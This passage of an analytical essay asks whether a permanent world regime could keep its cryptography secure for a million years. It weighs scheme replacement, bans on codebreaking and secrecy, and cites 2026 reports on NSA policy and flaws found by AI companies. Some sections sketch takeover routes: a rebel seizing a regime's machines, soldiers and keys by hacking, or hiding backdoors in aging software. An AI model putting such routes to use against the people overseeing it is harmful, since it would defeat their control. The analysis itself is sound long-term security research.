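| 3 | 45,000 years | about 200 years |
| 4 | 1.7 million years | about 500 years |

With four schemes and quick replacement, the regime would have slightly better than an even chance of lasting a million years. But the replacement time counts from when an enemy breaks a scheme, which may be long before the regime finds out, as happened with Enigma. The table also leaves out discoveries that would break all four schemes at once, such as the general method for reversing functions discussed in section 4.

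Four schemes would give a recorded message much less protection. The eavesdropper can wait for them to break one by one, and replacing a broken scheme doesn't change the recording. On average, the message would stay secret for only about 104 years.

### Twenty thousand replacements

A regime that used one scheme at a time, each lasting 50 years on average, would need 20,000 replacements in a million years. To have an even chance of surviving them all, it would have to keep the risk of fatal failure in each one to about 1 in 29,000. A replacement could fail, for example, if an attacker broke the old scheme before the new one was ready or took control of the changeover.

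If the regime used four schemes at a time, it would make nearly 80,000 replacements. A bad new scheme would matter less, because the other three would back it up. But the soldiers would use the same procedure each time to learn which schemes to accept, and an enemy who captured that procedure could replace all four. The chance of such a capture would have to be below about 1 in 110,000 for each replacement.

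If a scheme is equally likely to break in any year, replacing it early, say every ten years, only adds changeovers, because the new scheme is no safer than the old one. If schemes become more trustworthy as they survive, as Laplace's rule suggests, early replacement makes the regime less safe. (Replacing keys early can still help, because a thief may already have an old one.) The regime should therefore wait for a warning before it replaces a scheme, which means its security depends on getting that warning.

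Nobody has enough experience to show that the risk of a replacement failing can be as low as 1 in 29,000. It would take about 87,000 replacements without a failure to be 95 percent confident of that. There have been only a handful so far, and one of them, the retirement of MD5, was slow enough for the spyware Flame to exploit.

### How long real replacements take

Researchers described the first attack on SHA-1 in 2005. NIST told US federal agencies to stop signing with it by the end of 2013, and major browsers stopped trusting certificates that used it in 2017. In 2022 NIST set the end of 2030 as the date for phasing it out completely, 25 years after the first attack. The last column of the table shows how a regime would fare at that pace.

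The move to post-quantum schemes started slowly too, and NIST published its first standards 30 years after Shor's algorithm. Plans sped up in 2026. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google aims to finish in 2029. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had moved their target from several years away to the first half of 2027.

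A regime that owned every machine could probably do better than this. The NSA had to tell operators to begin by listing the public-key algorithms they used, whereas a regime could keep a complete list from the start and wouldn't have to persuade anyone to upgrade. But the NSA also told operators to deal with equipment that can't be patched, and a regime would have the same problem with any robot soldier whose signature scheme was built into its chip.

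Rushing an upgrade is also risky. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) fears an upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, which he thinks could disable important systems.

### Banning the search for attacks

If a ban on codebreaking made schemes last a thousand times as long, the regime would need only 20 replacements in a million years. If each had a 1 in 29 chance of failing, all 20 would succeed about half the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider complete stagnation as a way to keep values stable, and it would also help the regime's cryptography.

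A regime could freeze hardware more easily than ideas. Building a large quantum computer takes a laboratory full of equipment, which watchers would notice, so RSA could stay safe from Shor's algorithm for as long as the freeze lasted. But the attack that broke SIKE used an earlier theorem by Ernst Kani in pure mathematics. A ban broad enough to prevent that theorem would also have covered a great deal of harmless work, and it still wouldn't have removed theorems already published.

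A ban would also make the regime less likely to hear when a scheme is broken. Suppose that with open research somebody breaks a scheme every 50 years, and 1 in 1,000 of these breaks is by an enemy who keeps it secret. The regime hears about the other 999 and replaces the schemes, so it suffers one secret break every 50,000 years. Now suppose a ban makes breaks a hundred times rarer, but the only people still looking are criminals who tell nobody. The regime then suffers a secret break every 5,000 years, ten times as often as with open research. The ban would have to make breaks more than a thousand times rarer to help.

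The regime could avoid this by banning everyone except its own researchers from looking for flaws. If they kept finding flaws at the old rate while enemies' discoveries became a hundred times rarer, a secret break would happen about once in five million years. This is the best case for a ban. But the researchers would be insiders who knew how to break everything, and if they were copies of one AI, they would share blind spots.

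### Secrecy in 2026

The US government is considering a milder policy of this kind, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Its two unnamed sources said the NSA might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and demand a first look at significant findings. They also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI cryptography research at the agency's request. Reuters couldn't determine whether the proposals would become formal rules.

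Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans can't. One of the sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees what and when. Goldwasser accepts caution about publishing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries can make the same discoveries.

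These objections are strong for a country with rivals, but a world government would have no foreign laboratories to worry about. It would still have to keep secrets for far longer than anyone has managed. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the method now called RSA in 1973, and three academics reinvented it in 1977. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years, and a million years is more than 60,000 times as long. However, a dominant institution could stop outsiders from doing research, which the agencies keeping these secrets could not do.

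A ban would also stop researchers from finding flaws that already exist. If the world had banned such research in 2025, the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 would still be there, and nobody would be hurrying to move away from the systems that have them.

Keeping quiet about a discovered flaw is easier to defend. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that rumours can damage trust in secure communication more than the flaws themselves. Soghoian replies that silence causes panic, because the people who have to act don't know which algorithms are affected and the experts who do know can't tell them. A regime that could update all its machines by command would have less of this problem.

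But the updates would reveal information about the flaw. The NSA didn't name the flaw it was responding to, but Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators in its guidance to find and remove several encryption methods. Soghoian notes that Filippo Valsorda worked out what was probably weak from the choice of algorithms in that guidance. A rebel could study the regime's updates the same way, and would have until the last soldier was updated to find and use the flaw.

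Outsiders also can't tell who found a flaw first. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the technical chief of Britain's NCSC as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. A regime would be equally unsure whether its enemies already knew about a flaw.

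### Do old systems rot?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that large systems stay healthy as they age. *Will World Government Rot?* compares world government with firms, empires, legal systems and software, which tend to decay. It contrasts these with open industries and ecosystems, where competition keeps producing something new. A world government would have no such competition.

On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explained that a system becomes harder to adapt to other circumstances as it adapts to very specific ones. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* quotes him: "Large systems that have been modified end up harder to modify." Eventually people throw them away. If each change made the next one 0.1 percent more expensive, the last of the regime's 20,000 replacements would cost about 480 million times as much as the first.

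This is a serious objection to replacing schemes forever, but a weaker one to freezing a system. A program that nobody modifies doesn't become harder to modify, and error correction can preserve every bit of it. Frequent resets would stop the regime's AIs from becoming too specialised. The regime could also start again from a clean design now and then. Hanson is sceptical of complete rewrites because the old system keeps changing while engineers build the new one, but a frozen system wouldn't change during that time.

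Many of his examples also had competitors. Customers can leave a badly run firm, and neighbours can invade a weak empire. A world government might become slow, wasteful and stupid and still keep power because nobody else had an army. But its computer security would probably decay too, and it is easier to hide a backdoor in old software that no one fully understands.

### Karnofsky's weak point

In *Weak point in most important century*, Karnofsky lists what has kept past societies changing: ageing and death, new generations, rulers' limited control, natural events and the desire to improve things. He thinks advanced technology could remove or greatly weaken all of these. He is less sure it would do the same to competition between societies, because governments could still attack each other. Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, had criticised his earlier account on this point, and Karnofsky takes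 the criticism to imply that competition would fill the world with beings who did almost nothing but work.

He suggests several ways such competition might end. Whoever first developed AI that could automate research might turn a lead of a few months into centuries' worth of progress over everyone else. The major powers might divide the galaxy and agree to leave each other alone, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. These are reasonable replies to the threat of war, but none would stop a rebel who took over a government's computers from inside its territory. Such a rebel could also alter the resets that Karnofsky relies on (section 1).

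Karnofsky calls himself "far from confident" about lock-in, but he argues that it might eventually happen because a society that rejects it will have many more chances to change its mind, whereas one that chooses it for a few years might never escape. Poor computer security would give a locked-in society a way out. Suppose a free world has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of coming under a regime that tries to rule forever, and each such regime has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being overthrown by hacking. In the long run, the world would spend about 91 percent of its time under these regimes, although the average one would last only 10,000 years. Whoever overthrew one might also keep its soldiers, cameras and keys and rule in its place, in which case the world would be free even less of the time.
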